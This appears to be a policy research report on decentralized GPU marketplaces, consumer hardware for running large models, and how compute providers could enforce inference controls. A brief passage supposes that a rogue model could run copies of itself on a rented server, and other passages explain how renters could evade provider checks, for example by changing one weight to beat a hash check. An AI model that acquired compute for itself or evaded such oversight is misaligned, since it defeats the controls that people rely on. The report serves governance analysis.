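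For example, a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments locked after a week. Suppose the worker has posted no bond, audits detect cheating 90% of the time, and cheating on a job gains the worker as much as the whole payment. Auditing one job in 12,600 (90% of 14,000) is then enough.

A worker who does ten times as many jobs has ten times as much locked pay to lose, so the system can audit a tenth as large a share of its jobs. Every established worker therefore needs the same number of audits per day, about 0.32 with a safety factor of two, or roughly one every three days. New workers have little locked pay and need more checks, so the system always audits their first job and then gradually audits a smaller share. In the example, a new worker gets about 21 audits before its locked pay reaches the full amount. Someone who cheats and rejoins under a new name has to start again.

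The weak point is false alarms, because an honest worker who fails an audit by mistake also loses a week's pay. Lin and Zhang show that a workable audit rate exists only if:

f ÷ d ≤ ε ÷ γ

The new terms are f, the chance that an audit wrongly flags an honest job; ε, the share of income that honest workers will tolerate losing to such mistakes; and γ, the gain from cheating as a fraction of the payment. If workers tolerate a 1% loss and the other numbers stay the same, audits can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they check. If they wrongly flag 1%, any audit rate high enough to deter cheating would drive honest workers away. Locking up pay for longer doesn't help, because it raises the cost of false alarms in the same proportion as the penalty for cheating.

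It isn't clear that audits can be this accurate on a mixture of home computers. Lin and Zhang sent 32 requests to BeeNet, a small live network that also delays workers' pay and audits some of their jobs. For 16 of them, the software always chose the most likely token, and each of the two models gave the same answer word for word every time. But all 32 requests went to machines labeled as having the same gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. The test was also far too small to measure a false alarm rate near 1%.

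The proof also assumes that auditors don't collude with workers, and that workers who cheat gain only the computing they save. A worker who could sell customers' prompts might gain more.

Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would only assure customers that they got the model they ordered. They could still order a forbidden model if some worker was willing to run it. The digests could in principle help an investigator find where a known model had run, but a customer with something to hide could avoid creating these records by renting a whole machine and running the model there.

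### How many chips do the platforms have?

A platform's advertised total can include chips that their owners have withdrawn or that nobody is renting. Akash's total is the easiest for outsiders to check because the network publishes live data on its capacity.

Akash Network's review of 2025 claims more than 1,000 GPUs deployed and average utilization of 60%. Overclock Labs' *Prop 315*, a request for money from the network's community fund, says the company's incentive programs have brought in more than 1,100 high-end GPUs. The live counts are much lower. Messari's figures, as TokenPost reports them, show an average of 334 available GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, less than half the previous quarter's number, with 84 in use. (TokenPost gives utilization as 33.7%, but 84 is 25% of 334.) By June 23 the network had 249 GPUs, with 119 in use, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026).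 In November 2024, Akash Network's own counter showed 645 GPUs, with 427 in use.

Much of what remains depends on subsidies. Overclock Labs proposed to spend $1.67 million of community money on a year's supply of 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 older A100s. These 120 chips would be about half of the network's total in June. Tenants paid $253,250 for leases in the first quarter, or about $1 million a year at that rate, which is less than the proposed subsidy. According to Akash Network, customers have bought about $5 million of computing on Akash since it began. CoreWeave earned about a thousand times as much in 2025 alone.

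The numbers for the other platforms are the platforms' own claims. Vast.ai advertises more than 20,000 GPUs of at least 68 types and more than 700,000 transactions a month, though the number of chips in use can't be worked out from that. An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 20,000 GPUs would equal about 7,000 H100e if they were all RTX 4090s and 20,000 if they were all H100s. The real mix includes both, along with newer data center chips and older gaming cards.

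Salad, a Utah company that pays people for the use of their gaming PCs, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. Those GPUs would amount to 20,000 H100e if they were all RTX 4090s, but only 3,000 H100e if they were all midrange cards such as the RTX 3060, which has about a twentieth of an H100's speed.

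Hyperbolic, which resells capacity from other clouds, reports that about $200 million of GPU capacity connects to its software each year (Nexithon Technologies, *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market*, 2026). At $1.50 to $2 an hour, the rates in Overclock Labs' proposal for an H100 and an H200, that would pay for 11,000 to 15,000 chips running all year.

| Platform | Its own claim | Live count | In use | Most it could be in H100e |
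|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | 20,000+ GPUs | Unknown | Unknown | about 20,000 |
| Salad | 60,000+ GPUs active daily | Unknown | Unknown | about 20,000 |
| Hyperbolic | $200 million of capacity a year | Unknown | Unknown | about 15,000 |
| Akash | 1,000+ GPUs deployed in 2025 | 249 | 119 | about 250 |
| io.net | 300,000+ "verified" GPUs | Unknown | Unknown | about 300,000 |
| RunPod | No usable figure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
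| Render | No usable figure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The upper limits for Vast.ai and io.net assume that their GPUs are no more powerful than an H100 on average.

Without io.net, the total is at most about 55,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the roughly 20 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Even if RunPod were as large as Vast.ai and Hyperbolic together, the share would still be below 0.5%. Render would probably add little inference capacity, because it has focused on rendering graphics.

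io.net's claim would raise the total to about 355,000 H100e, or 1.8%, but there is good reason to doubt that many of its chips are at work. If customers rented 300,000 GPUs all year at just 10 cents an hour, they would pay $263 million. When Akash was earning about $4.3 million a year, it brought in more fees than any other network of this kind, according to Lim, in *Akash Network Founder Unveils Plan to Scale GPU Supply*. Unless io.net has grown enormously since then, most of the GPUs it lists must be idle, unsuitable or no longer there.

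These percentages are also rough because the platforms' figures are mostly from 2026, while the 20 million figure is from the end of 2025 and excludes gaming cards, which make up all of Salad's fleet and part of Vast.ai's.

### Brokers and gamers

Nearly all of Hyperbolic's computing capacity belongs to existing cloud companies. Its website offers idle chips from about 30 neoclouds. Neoclouds pay for their chips over several years, but many customers want them for only a few weeks, which leaves gaps between rentals. One customer's chief technology officer said a reserved contract through Hyperbolic cost 35% less than renting the same kind of chip on demand.

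A broker like this changes who deals with the customer but doesn't add any chips. Hyperbolic takes payment in advance and may shut down a customer's machines when the balance reaches zero, so it has some of the same powers as Vast.ai. It plans to let customers resell rented capacity they don't need, which might put two or three sales between a chip's owner and the person using it. An estimate of how much capacity a control would miss should count the chips Hyperbolic offers only once, as part of the neoclouds' holdings.

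Data centers also supply much of what the marketplaces and networks offer. Vast.ai advertises more than 40 data centers, and its verification system gives priority to data center chips and multi-card servers. Verified machines must have no other use, so a PC that its owner still plays games on can't qualify. Akash's providers have mostly been data center operators, according to TokenPost. Akash only began to accept home computers in February 2026, through a trial program called Homenode for owners of a few high-end cards.

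Individuals may well supply most of the GPUs in this tier outside io.net, because Salad alone lists three times as many GPUs as Vast.ai. Individuals' share of the computing power is much harder to estimate. It could be below 10% if Salad's cards are mostly midrange and data centers own nearly everything on Vast.ai, or around 70% if Salad's cards are all RTX 4090s and individuals own most of the cards on Vast.ai. The low end is more likely, since few gamers own a card as fast as an RTX 4090.

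More companies are trying to recruit gamers. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that two start-ups, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Austin, were building marketplaces for inference on idle PCs. Far Labs' software splits a model into pieces, runs them on several machines and combines the results. Both companies are aiming at small open-weight models and isolate customers' jobs from the rest of the owner's computer.

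Idle hardware can be cheap because the owner has already paid for it, but each request may cost more to serve than in an efficient data center. Kakkad and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers. A central service costs $6,000 a month plus $0.0004 per request, while a scattered pool costs $1,500 a month plus $0.0012 per request. The pool is cheaper up to about 5.6 million requests a month.

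Owners also need enough customers to make a profit. At BeeNet's prices, the owner of a graphics card earns 5.6 cents per million tokens. Lin and Zhang calculate that a card serving one request at a time, at 100 tokens per second, uses 7.8 cents of electricity per million tokens, so the owner loses money. If the card handles several requests together and reaches 400 tokens per second, the electricity costs 1.9 cents per million tokens. A card that kept up this pace all year would earn its owner about $460 after electricity.

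## What can consumer and scattered hardware run?

A top gaming card can run a model with up to about 40 billion weights. The best open-weight models have more than a trillion, so they need a server or a desktop with an unusual amount of memory. Home machines linked over the internet can hold a model of that size between them, but each user would get only one or two tokens per second.

### Memory, reading speed and links

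The weights have to fit in memory, and the space they take up is simple to calculate:

weight memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Many models store each weight in two bytes. People who run models on small machines often round the weights to four bits, or half a byte, which slightly reduces quality. A model with 70 billion weights then needs 35 gigabytes of memory instead of 140.

The software also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far. In its study of consumer cards, Epoch AI allows about 6.6 gigabytes for the cache in an 8,000-token conversation and 2 more for the software itself. That leaves room for about 27 billion four-bit weights on Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, and about 40 billion on the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can produce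 20,000 tokens for one question. The cache then grows to about 15 gigabytes, and the limits drop to roughly 11 billion and 25 billion weights.

Because each new token means rereading the weights, the next limit is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. For one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes per second from its memory, so it can generate at most about 80 tokens per second with a 40-billion-weight model, which takes up about 22 gigabytes. Speculative decoding gets past this ceiling by having a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the best versions make generation about three times as fast.

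Most of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, in which much of the model is divided into separate blocks and a small component picks a few of them for each token. This reduces the bytes read per token but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different blocks, so all of them have to be ready.

Amazon's Ergo is a current example. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it as the best American open-weight model. It has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At half a byte per weight, it takes up 550 gigabytes of memory, but the hardware reads only 27.5 gigabytes per token, so it can run as fast as a 55-billion-weight model.

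The third limit is the speed of the links between chips when a model is spread over several of them. In a server, the chips usually share the work on every layer of the model and exchange partial results many times per token, which requires very fast links. Machines with slow links can instead hold different layers, with each machine passing its results to the next. This requires exchanging much less data, but each machine has to wait for the one before it.

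### One large model on four setups

The estimates below are for Ergo with four-bit weights and leave out the time to process the prompt. They assume a home computer uses 200 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 3 cents an hour per machine.

**A gaming PC with an RTX 5090** can hold less than a sixteenth of the model on the card. It has to read the rest from its drive, since few gaming PCs have hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes per second, so each token takes about four seconds and a 500-word answer would take about 45 minutes.

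Apple's largest Mac Studio of 2025 had 512 gigabytes of memory and could read it at about 800 gigabytes per second. Ergo is slightly too large to fit. Rounding its weights to three bits shrinks it to about 410 gigabytes but lowers its quality further. The machine could then generate at most about 39 tokens per second. If it reaches half of that, one person gets about 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. If the $10,000 price is spread over three years of constant use, a million tokens cost about $6. Someone who used the machine for two hours a day would pay more than ten times as much per token.

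**A server with eight H200s.** Together, the eight chips hold 1,128 gigabytes and read 38.4 terabytes per second. The formula gives a ceiling of about 1,400 tokens per second for one user, but real servers are much slower. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs of a similar language model, Kimi K2.5, and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds per token to communication and other delays. With the same losses, Ergo would generate about 135 tokens per second. At $2 an hour per chip, the H200 rate in Overclock Labs' proposal, a lone user would pay about $33 per million tokens.

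**Twenty gaming PCs linked over the internet**, each with an RTX 5090, can split a model so that each holds a twentieth of its layers. If passing data from one PC to the next takes 30 milliseconds, each token spends 0.6 seconds in transit and only about 0.03 seconds being processed, so one user gets about 1.6 tokens per second.

| Setup | One user (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens, one user | Many users (total tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens, many users |
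|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC | 0.25 | $33 (electricity only) | – | – |
| 512-gigabyte desktop | 20 | $6 (in constant use) | – | – |
| Eight-H200 server | 135 | $33 | 4,300 (256 users) | $1 |
| Twenty linked PCs | 1.6 | $105 (electricity only) | 160 (100 users) | $1 (electricity only) |

### Why sharing favors data centers

The desktop is cheaper than the rented server for one person who uses it all day, but the server becomes much cheaper when many people share it.

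With 256 users, the server has to read nearly all 550 gigabytes of the model at each step instead of 27.5, because the users' tokens use different blocks of it. It also reads about 70 gigabytes of KV cache if the conversations are about 8,500 tokens long and Ergo's cache is as compact as Kimi K2.6's. Each step takes about 59 milliseconds instead of 7.4 but produces 256 tokens instead of one, so the cost of a million tokens falls from $33 to about $1. Each user gets 17 tokens per second.

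A desktop can't gain as much from batching. With only four users, their tokens mostly need different blocks, so the machine reads almost four times as much as it would for one user, and total output barely rises. Batching raises total output substantially for this kind of model once there are enough users for each block to serve several at a time, but by then the cache may no longer fit in the desktop's memory.

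Running out of memory can also slow a server down. Wing VC describes a late 2024 test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. A server with eight H100s produced 643 tokens per second because it had no memory left for larger batches. A server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips, which have more memory, produced about 1,970, even though AMD's software was less mature.

The largest systems do better still. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens per second from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, while giving each user at least 35. Even at $10 an hour per chip, a million tokens would cost 50 cents. In Epoch AI's basic calculation, the rack's total output rises until about 870 people are using it. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic speed is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down.

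These figures assume prompts of 8,000 tokens. Software agents often need much longer prompts to hold code, documents and the results of earlier steps. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. An agent with a long history can therefore use as much hardware as dozens of people asking short questions.

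Large batches also make users wait longer for an answer to begin. In the Vera Rubin test that Nexithon Technologies describes, nine out of ten requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds when the system handled five at a time, and within 9.2 seconds when it handled 1,536.

One user with hundreds of agents can fill a batch without other customers, and a rogue model could do the same with copies of itself. If the model could pay for one whole server, it would get the same low cost per token as a commercial host.

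### Can home machines share one model?

For machines in a chain, the time per token is roughly:

time per token = number of links × delay per link + time to read the weights used

Faster graphics cards reduce only the second part, which is about 5% of the total in the twenty-PC example. Faster broadband hardly helps either, because only some tens of kilobytes pass between machines for each token, so nearly all of the delay is travel time. Using fewer machines with more memory, or machines that are close together, helps far more. In one building, where a link might take a millisecond, the same twenty PCs could produce more than 20 tokens per second.

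Petals, a research project that began in 2022, showed that the idea works. Volunteers each held some of a model's layers, and a user's request passed from one volunteer to the next. Its developers ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on consumer cards at about one token per second. They later reported up to 6 tokens per second for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, which needs fewer machines. Those speeds are consistent with the estimate for Ergo. Newer cards can't have improved them much, because most of the time is spent sending data between machines.

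More recent projects are cautious about splitting large models across machines. In November 2026, Kakkad and colleagues warned against assuming that this works efficiently over ordinary internet connections. They based their economic case on sending each whole request to a single machine instead. They offer hypotheses to test rather than measured speeds. Far Labs does split models between gaming PCs, but it is aiming at small models.

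A slow chain can still do a lot of work in total, because the PCs can process other users' tokens while one user's token is in transit. The twenty cards have enough spare memory for about 100 conversations of 8,500 tokens each. Serving them all at once would raise total output to about 160 tokens per second and cut the electricity cost to about $1 per million tokens, which matches the full rental price of the shared server. But if each owner also wanted 20 cents an hour, the total would be about $8 per million tokens. The chain would suit work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarizing a large archive overnight.

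Home machines also go offline without warning. If each PC has a 1% chance of going offline in a given hour, a chain of twenty has an 18% chance of losing at least one in that hour. A replacement would have to download the lost PC's 27.5 gigabytes of weights, which takes more than half an hour at 100 megabits per second. An operator could keep spare copies of each part of the model on other machines, but that would require more than twenty PCs.

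### How much gaming hardware is there?

Nobody publishes a count of the gaming cards in use. Manufacturers have shipped very roughly 35 million a year for desktop computers, so perhaps 150 million fairly recent ones are still working. Most are much closer in speed to an RTX 3060 (a twentieth of an H100) than to an RTX 4090 (a third), so the estimate here uses an average of 7% of an H100. That gives about 10 million H100e, half the total for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

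Very little of this is available to anyone but the owners. The percentages in the table below are guesses, meant to show which reductions matter most.

| Discount | Assumption | H100e left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 million cards at 7% of an H100 | about 10 million |
| Memory | 3% have at least 24 gigabytes; these average 30% of an H100 | about 1.4 million |
| Idle time | On but unused for eight hours a day | about 450,000 |
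| Access | 1% to 10% of owners rent them out | 4,500 to 45,000 |

The access discount may still be too small. Salad, one of the largest companies recruiting gamers, has 60,000 active cards, or one in every 2,500 of the assumed 150 million. But higher pay could attract more owners, and malware could take over cards without their owners' consent.

How much of the 10 million H100e to discount for limited memory depends on the model. Cards with 8 or 12 gigabytes can run models with several billion weights, so far more of the total would count for those models. For a model like Ergo, even the 24-gigabyte cards are useful only in long chains. For models that large, Li's broader measure of chips would presumably rate scattered gaming cards lower than H100e does.

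The table leaves out Macs and other computers whose main processor can use a large pool of memory. They add little computing power, but a 512-gigabyte desktop can run a model that would otherwise need a dozen or more top gaming cards.

### How far behind are the models that people can download?

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and finds that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less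 than eight hours.

On December 3, 2026, Raschka calculated that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka used a different index from Epoch AI and measured the lag on a single day, so this figure doesn't show that the gap has narrowed since Epoch AI's estimate. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, and it was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

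All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Companies may have had stronger private models for months, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

The leading open models are also getting harder to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight H200s. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200s hold 1,440 gigabytes, by SemiAnalysis' figures, which leaves almost no memory for users' conversations. Even Moonshot didn't have enough hardware. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after presenting the model, Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot plans to publish the weights, which would let other companies host the model on their own chips.

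The best open models that fit on a single gaming card reach a given level of ability months after the best closed models. Epoch AI measured this lag for top consumer cards, using data up to August 2025. It averaged about six months on a composite index, a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and twelve on a site where users vote for the better of two answers. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a model from LG with 32 billion weights, scored 74% in July 2025.

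Lags on benchmarks may understate the practical gap, because developers of small models often tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI also assumed 8,000-token conversations, and an agent that needs many more tokens would have to use a smaller model. Its figures are more than a year old, and the best open models have since grown far too large to fit on one card.

Still, the hardware needed for a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year because of better chips, more efficient models and competition. Restricting large servers may therefore keep an ability off consumer hardware for only a year or so after the ability first appears.

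### Are small models enough to do harm?

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) argues that governments focus too much on models that need a lot of computing power. It says that models with fewer than 30 billion weights can already support many kinds of fraud and manipulation, and that they run on hardware that no export control or computing threshold covers.

Part of the evidence comes from a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 open models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. For an average of 35%, the required size fell about tenfold in a year.

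Puri also estimated how much computing power a malicious campaign needs. Puri took real cases, including a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit, and broke each one down into text, images or audio. Puri then measured the computing power needed to generate each kind of content on a V100, an Nvidia data center chip from 2017, varying details such as image size and message length. Ten V100s would be enough for the most demanding version of any of these campaigns, and someone could buy them on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

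A rough calculation supports the estimate of computing power. Puri puts the Brexit campaign at 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 100 tokens each, 100,000 posts come to 10 million tokens. A gaming card that generates 40 tokens per second would finish in about three days, and much sooner if it generated several posts at once.

The claim about ability is less certain because, as Puri admits, models of this size have not been fully proven capable of carrying out the campaigns. The best score on the leaderboard was 52%, so the tenfold fall at 35% applies to models well short of the best, even among open models. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

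Some of Puri's other evidence is more direct. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion weights wrote political messages that were more persuasive than no message and about as persuasive as those from many larger models. In others, people recognized fake images and voices from small models only about 60% of the time. But the evidence on phishing (fraudulent messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or money) comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri counts it because several small open models now rank higher than Claude 3.5 on a site where users compare chatbots' answers, though those rankings don't measure skill at phishing.

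Besides writing the messages, a fraudster also needs accounts that platforms don't block, a list of targets and a way to collect the money. Puri makes a similar point about biology, where a model might design a virus but someone would need a laboratory to make it. Banks, social networks and laboratories may therefore be better able to stop these harms than any company that rents out chips.

Hacking probably depends more on large models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 Epoch AI report that GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 is almost certainly too large for a gaming card. If hacking ability reaches smaller models as quickly as benchmark scores have, a model that fits on one card might do the same within a year.

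Puri concludes that governments would do too much damage by lowering their computing thresholds. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system takes more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop this work.

Another objection is that limits on computing power would at least keep attackers from operating at scale. Puri replies that a small campaign can do serious damage, but accepts that scale matters for threats such as mass surveillance. Scale also matters for running many capable agents. Four rented servers with eight H200s each could run about 1,000 agents on Ergo at once. Matching the servers' token output with chains of home computers would take about 2,200 PCs with RTX 5090s, and each agent would work at a tenth of the speed.

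## How could governments enforce inference controls through a few large firms?

Governments often make companies enforce rules against their own customers. Banks must check who opens an account and act on suspicious payments, and airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out AI chips could enforce AI rules in a similar way. For inference, this works best when the company also runs the model. A company that rents out only the hardware can count a customer's chips and cut the customer off, but it usually can't tell which model the customer is running.

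### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues use "compute provider" to mean any firm that makes computing power available for AI, including one like Meta that mainly supplies itself. As securers, these firms would protect model weights and other secrets from theft. As record keepers, they would track who rented which hardware and for how long, so that investigators could trace an incident to a customer. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their use of the hardware matches what they declared. As enforcers, they would slow, suspend or refuse customers who broke the rules.

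Much of the enforcement would require nothing new, because providers already keep usage records for billing and close accounts. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read several firms' privacy policies. They conclude that providers could probably also recognize large training and inference jobs and estimate how much computing each used. But a provider can't check the details of a job, such as which model it runs, without looking at the customer's code or data. Providers normally promise not to look unless the law compels them or they need to keep their systems working.

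The plan also depends on the provider being independent of the developer. Google runs its own models on its own chips, and a firm in that position has little reason to report itself. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases. They also worry about close partnerships, because a cloud company that has invested in a developer gains from the developer's progress.

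### Which parts carry over from training to inference?

The proposal mainly targeted the training of the most advanced models. The US government had just set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run, which takes tens of thousands of H100s about three months. Very few customers can rent that much computing power, so a provider can ignore nearly all of its customers. But an inference customer may need only one server, and a threshold low enough to include that customer would also include many start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses.

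Heim and colleagues think a developer would find it hard to stay under a training threshold by dividing the run among several providers. Each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, the developer would need more than ten large providers and would have to coordinate them over slow links. Inference doesn't have this problem because separate copies of a model can work independently. The four servers that could run 1,000 agents on Ergo could belong to four different companies without slowing the agents down.

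Recognizing the type of job is also less useful for controlling inference than for controlling training. Large training runs have a distinctive pattern in which thousands of chips stay busy at a steady rate, exchange a lot of data with each other, and send little to the outside world. A provider that sees this pattern and finds no matching report has probably found a violation. Inference is an everyday use of rented chips, so a provider that recognizes it still doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

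Errors also matter more when a provider has to check many small jobs. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues describe, software sorted AI jobs by the type of model with 95% accuracy. At that rate, a provider would get about one wrong if it checked 20 very large customers, but about 5,000 wrong if it checked 100,000 small jobs, and somebody would have to investigate those errors.

Record keeping carries over better, since providers bill small customers as well as large ones. But a record may identify only an account, and one account may carry requests from thousands of people or agents whom the provider has never dealt with. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a training customer is typically one identifiable company with a long job, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by software.

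Measuring the total amount of computing carries over too. A provider can work out the most a customer could have done from its bill:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds rented

For inference, this limits how many copies of a model the customer could have run and how fast. At the speed estimated earlier for a busy server, someone who rents four servers with eight H200s each for 30 days could generate at most about 45 billion tokens with Ergo. The provider can calculate that limit without knowing whether the customer ran Ergo.

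Cutting off a customer stops their inference immediately, but a customer who has kept a copy of the weights can start again elsewhere. Ergo's 550 gigabytes of weights would take about seven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, so one provider's cutoff achieves little unless the others refuse the same customer.

### What can a provider see and do?

The answer depends mostly on who controls the software that runs the model.

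| | Provider hosts the model | Provider rents out virtual machines | Provider rents out bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Tokens in every request | Machines, hours, power and traffic; often how busy the chips are | Servers, hours, power and traffic |
| Recognizing the model | Yes | Not without inspecting the customer's data | Not without access to the customer's servers |
| Slowing a customer | Lower the limit on requests or tokens | Stop some machines or refuse to start more | Take back some servers |
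| Cutting a customer off | Close the account or withdraw the model | Stop the machines | Disconnect the network or the power |

Hosted model services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and the developers' own, run the model for the customer. The host knows which model is answering, counts the tokens and can slow a single customer by a precise amount. Anthropic's published limits range from 30,000 input tokens a minute in the lowest paid tier to up to 10 million in the highest. Moving a customer from the highest tier to the lowest could cut its maximum input rate more than 300-fold without affecting anyone else.

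A host may still choose not to keep what it sees. Ansari reports that OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but lets approved customers opt out of having their content retained. Some hosts also run weights that the customer supplies. The host could check a hash of those weights against a list of forbidden models, but the customer could evade the check by changing a single weight.

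**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on all or part of a physical server. The provider controls the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and keeps customers apart. In principle, the provider could use it to look at a customer's files or memory, but this would break its promises of confidentiality. The protected areas on newer processors are meant to make such access impossible.

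The 95% result suggests that software can tell some types of model apart indirectly, by measuring how they use a chip. However, the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs vary much more. Customers could also disguise their jobs, though this would usually make the jobs run more slowly. A model retrained for a harmful purpose does the same calculations as the original with different numbers, so these measurements would hardly distinguish the two.

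With bare metal rentals, the customer installs all the software, including the operating system. The provider still has power and network data, which may help it distinguish training from inference but don't identify the model being run.

Limiting a bare metal customer's network speed would do little to slow inference. A server that produces 4,300 tokens per second for 256 users sends out only about 17 kilobytes of text per second, far less than any data center connection can carry. The provider would have to block almost all of the connection's capacity before users noticed. Taking servers back works better, although the contract may not allow it.

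Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models, have reasons to want bare metal. Their weights and software are among their most valuable secrets, and their cloud providers are often competitors, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop their own models. A lab also fills whole clusters, so the provider doesn't need a hypervisor to divide servers among customers. If the lab has reserved the cluster for years, the bill may be the same whether the chips are busy or idle, which gives the provider one less reason to monitor them closely.

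The provider knows who such a customer is and how many chips it has. But if a government ordered a lab to stop running a particular model, the provider couldn't confirm that the lab had complied. It would see much the same power use and traffic if the lab moved the chips to another model. An unauthorized copy running inside the cluster would also look like part of the lab's normal work.

Providers may hesitate to use the power they have. Disconnecting a frontier lab would interrupt services that millions of people use. A neocloud that depends on one or two customers would probably want a clear legal order before disconnecting its largest customer.

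A government could therefore enforce limits on who may rent hardware, or how much they may rent, under all three arrangements. But to enforce a ban on a particular model, it needs whoever controls the software to cooperate. Attestation methods might eventually change this, because a provider could require renters to prove which model they are running. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has yet fully tested these methods in commercial use.

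### Twenty mechanisms, fifteen of them on sale

Ansari examined how many tools for governing inference already exist and produced a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms in September 2026. Six monitor inference, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims about it, for example by attesting which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce rules, for example through rate limits, output filters, or procedures for suspending a customer.

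Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology in a commercial product | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires research and development | Important parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 |
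| Speculative | The mechanism exists only as an academic idea | 1 |

The evidence came from academic papers and from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, with Amazon's covered in less detail. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Ansari acknowledges that seven mechanisms are too few for a precise estimate. In both disagreements, the second rater was more cautious about a mechanism that Ansari counts as deployable, so accepting the second rater's view would reduce the number of deployable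 mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen.

"Currently deployable" also means only that a regulator could build on an existing product, which may fall well short of what the regulator needs. For example, providers log the region that handles a request, but this doesn't prove where the chips are. They publish the results of safety tests, but outsiders have to trust that the reports are honest and complete. Methods that would give outsiders stronger evidence, such as cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer, are mostly in the lower categories.

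All four companies in the sample sell access to models they host. The fifteen mechanisms therefore show what a provider can do when it controls the software, but not that a neocloud could do the same for a customer renting bare metal servers.

Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. A user sends prompts to a model that someone else runs. A deployer runs the model and so controls the software around it. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against each opponent.

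| Opponent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A high-capability deployer is an opponent with the resources of a state. Seventeen mechanisms are inadequate against it, mainly because it can run models on its own infrastructure and leave out any filters, logs or limits. Ansari considers three partly adequate: attestation from protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and rate limits.

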